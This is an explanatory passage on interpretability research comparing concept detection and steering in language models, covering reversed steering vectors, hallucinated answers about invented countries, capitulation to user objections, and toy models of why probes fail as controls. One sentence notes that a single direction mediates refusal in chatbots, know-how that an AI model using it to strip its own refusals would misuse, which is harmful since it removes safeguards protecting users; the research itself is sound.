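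They steered one head at a time, choosing heads whose mean difference detected the concept well, usually with an AUROC of at least 0.85. They tried more than 40 positive and negative strengths and discarded those that broke the model's answers. One vector in Qwen detected wealth-seeking answers with an AUROC of 0.97, but the more of it they added, the less the model favoured such answers, across the whole range of strengths.

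For each model and concept, the researchers used validation data to pick the three strongest reversed vectors and the three strongest ordinary ones, then confirmed the effects on new questions. Because they selected these 90 vectors for their strength, the sample doesn't show how common reversal is.

Reversed vectors also leave a trace inside the model before it writes anything. Let $x$ be a later head's output, $x_\alpha$ its output when an earlier head is steered with strength $\alpha$, and $d$ the later head's own mean difference. Torop and colleagues measured

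$$\kappa(\alpha) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_\alpha - x)\cdot d\big]}{\text{standard deviation of } x\cdot d}$$

If $\kappa$ rises with $\alpha$, adding the vector makes the later head's output look more as if the concept were present. For reversed vectors, $\kappa$ usually falls as $\alpha$ rises. The slope of $\kappa$ against $\alpha$, averaged over later heads that detect the concept, distinguished reversed vectors from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.91. Torop and colleagues treat the fall in $\kappa$ as a symptom of reversal and don't claim that it explains why vectors reverse.

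They then used the slope to repair Inference-Time Intervention, which pushes every selected head in the direction of its mean difference. They reversed the push in heads with a negative slope and had the models write free-form answers. The experiments covered promoting and suppressing each concept in each model. Results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%, and all three failures were in Qwen. These gains suggest that negative slopes aren't rare among heads selected for detection accuracy.

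### Invented countries and refusals

Adding a mean difference to the residual stream can also have the opposite of the intended effect. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model made up an answer about 70% of the time. From layer 5 onwards, a logistic probe separated the invented entities from real ones perfectly. The mean difference also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

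Galeone and colleagues also built directions by hand from the model's output-word matrix, which holds one vector for each token. For a detection direction, they averaged the vectors of five cautious opening words and subtracted the average for five confident ones. They built a refusal direction the same way from words typical of refusing and complying. The refusal direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the detection direction, an angle of 83 degrees, and a cosine of −0.06 with the mean difference.

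The 0.12 may have little to do with how the model represents uncertainty, because the word lists overlap:

- **Cautious:** "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This"
- **Confident:** "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1"
- **Refusing:** "No", "cannot", "doesn't", "I"
- **Complying:** "The", "Yes", "is", "It"

Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", but "It" has opposite signs in the two. If the tokens' vectors were perpendicular and equally long, these overlaps alone would give a cosine of 0.11 between the directions. Galeone and colleagues found values from 0.12 to 0.20 in four models and take this consistency as a sign of a general pattern, but reusing the same lists would also produce similar values.

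The hand-built detection direction steered the model even though it is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. Steering with it cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%. In a small test on 20 invented entities, the model refused 60% of the time without steering, 85% with the detection direction, and 80% with the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it. The last two figures differ by one answer, so the two directions increased refusals about equally well in this test.

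On harder questions, steering with the detection direction rotated 15 degrees towards refusal raised refusals from 40% to 73% for names that sound invented and from 13% to 60% for plausible names. The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. Galeone and colleagues compared this vector only with no steering on these questions, so the rotation itself may have contributed little.

They also found that a low cosine between the detection and control directions doesn't predict that a behaviour will be hard to steer. The same model always put code-fence marks around JSON output, and adding one direction from the output-word matrix removed them every time. That direction was nearly perpendicular to the mean difference between activations with and without the marks, and the detection and control directions for invented entities were nearly perpendicular too. The two cases differed in how well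 the control direction worked as a detector, with an AUROC of about 1 for the code fences and only about 0.7 for the refusal direction on invented entities.

### Does better separation predict more control?

Separation along the steering vector is a more useful guide. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) computed a mean-difference vector in Llama-2-7B-Chat for each of 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Adding the vector raised the log-odds of the intended answer on average, but lowered them for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

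Steering was more reliable when the class means were far apart relative to the spread within each class along the line between the means. It was also more reliable when the differences within individual question pairs pointed in similar directions, so their average represented them well.

A probe can be accurate even when a behaviour is hard to steer. For such behaviours, the two classes often overlapped heavily along the mean difference, but logistic regression still found a direction that separated them with little overlap. Braun also computed vectors from seven prompt formats. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no format clearly gave better steering.

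Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a similar relationship by removing directions. They asked models factual questions and objected to the correct answers. They then took the mean difference between activations when the model switched to a wrong answer and when it kept the correct answer to the same question. They projected this direction out at every layer and measured how often the model switched answers on new questions.

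| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in switching, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the best detector had a clear effect, reducing switches by about a quarter. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that detection quality predicts causal relevance, but three models are weak evidence for this. The interval for the smallest model includes −4.8, so its direction might matter as much as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The evidence against an effect is stronger for Llama, though about 13% of its answers in that test were repetition loops, with or without the direction. Removing a direction can have much larger effects. Work from 2024 found that a single mean-difference direction mediates refusal in many chatbots.

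### Why detection need not give control

When a later layer computes a weighted sum of activations with weights $\beta$, adding a vector $v$ to the activations changes the sum by $\beta \cdot v$. How well $v$ detects a concept depends only on how the activations are distributed along $v$, not on $\beta$.

Later layers may not use the direction, in which case $\beta \cdot v$ is zero. When Galeone and colleagues removed the component along the detection direction from a late activation, the model's predicted next word hardly changed. Timing could matter too, since by the later layers the model may already have used the information or copied it to other tokens. Bajwa and Poesio detected high stakes best at layer 20 and sycophancy best at layer 19, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10.

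Reversed vectors are harder to explain, because EleutherAI showed that adding the mean difference raises any linear readout that beats a constant guess. But this is guaranteed only when the mean difference covers everything the readout uses, and Torop and colleagues steered one head at a time. Suppose two heads each output a number that is 1 higher when the concept is present, and a later layer computes the first number minus half the second. The result is 0.5 higher when the concept is present, so it tracks the concept correctly. Adding 1 to both heads also raises the result by 0.5, but adding 1 to the second head alone lowers it by 0.5. Steering the second head can therefore push the wrong way even if that head detects the concept perfectly, because the later layer subtracts half its output.

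The guarantee also fails if the readout doesn't predict the concept. The mean difference for invented entities had a slightly negative cosine with the refusal direction, so readings along the refusal direction would be slightly lower, on average, for invented entities than for real ones. Adding the mean difference would lower them further.

The best detectors also put large weights on coordinates that barely vary, which is a problem for steering. Suppose the class means differ by 1 on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1, and by 0.1 on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.05. The Fisher direction is then proportional to (1, 40). If the later layers use only the first coordinate, a step along this direction that raises it by 1 also raises the second by 40, or 800 standard deviations. A step of the length given by Marks and Tegmark's rule stays within the normal range but raises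 the first coordinate by only 0.003. This may be why the Fisher direction caused refusals and repetition in Llama-3.1-8B without changing much else. Adding the mean difference at normal strength moves the average negative activation to the average positive one, so it is less likely to push activations outside the range the model usually encounters.

Finally, later layers may use a feature only in combination with others. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is $\max(0,\, c + r - 1.5)$, where $c$ is 1 for an unfamiliar name and $r$ is 1 for a request for a fact. Raising $c$ from 0 to 1 has no effect when $r$ is 0, but raises the result by 0.5 when $r$ is 1. If the output instead depends on $c$ multiplied by a feature that is positive in some contexts and negative in others, raising $c$ will have opposite effects in different contexts. That would fit Braun's finding that about a third of questions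 moved the wrong way, and no single strength or sign could correct all of them.
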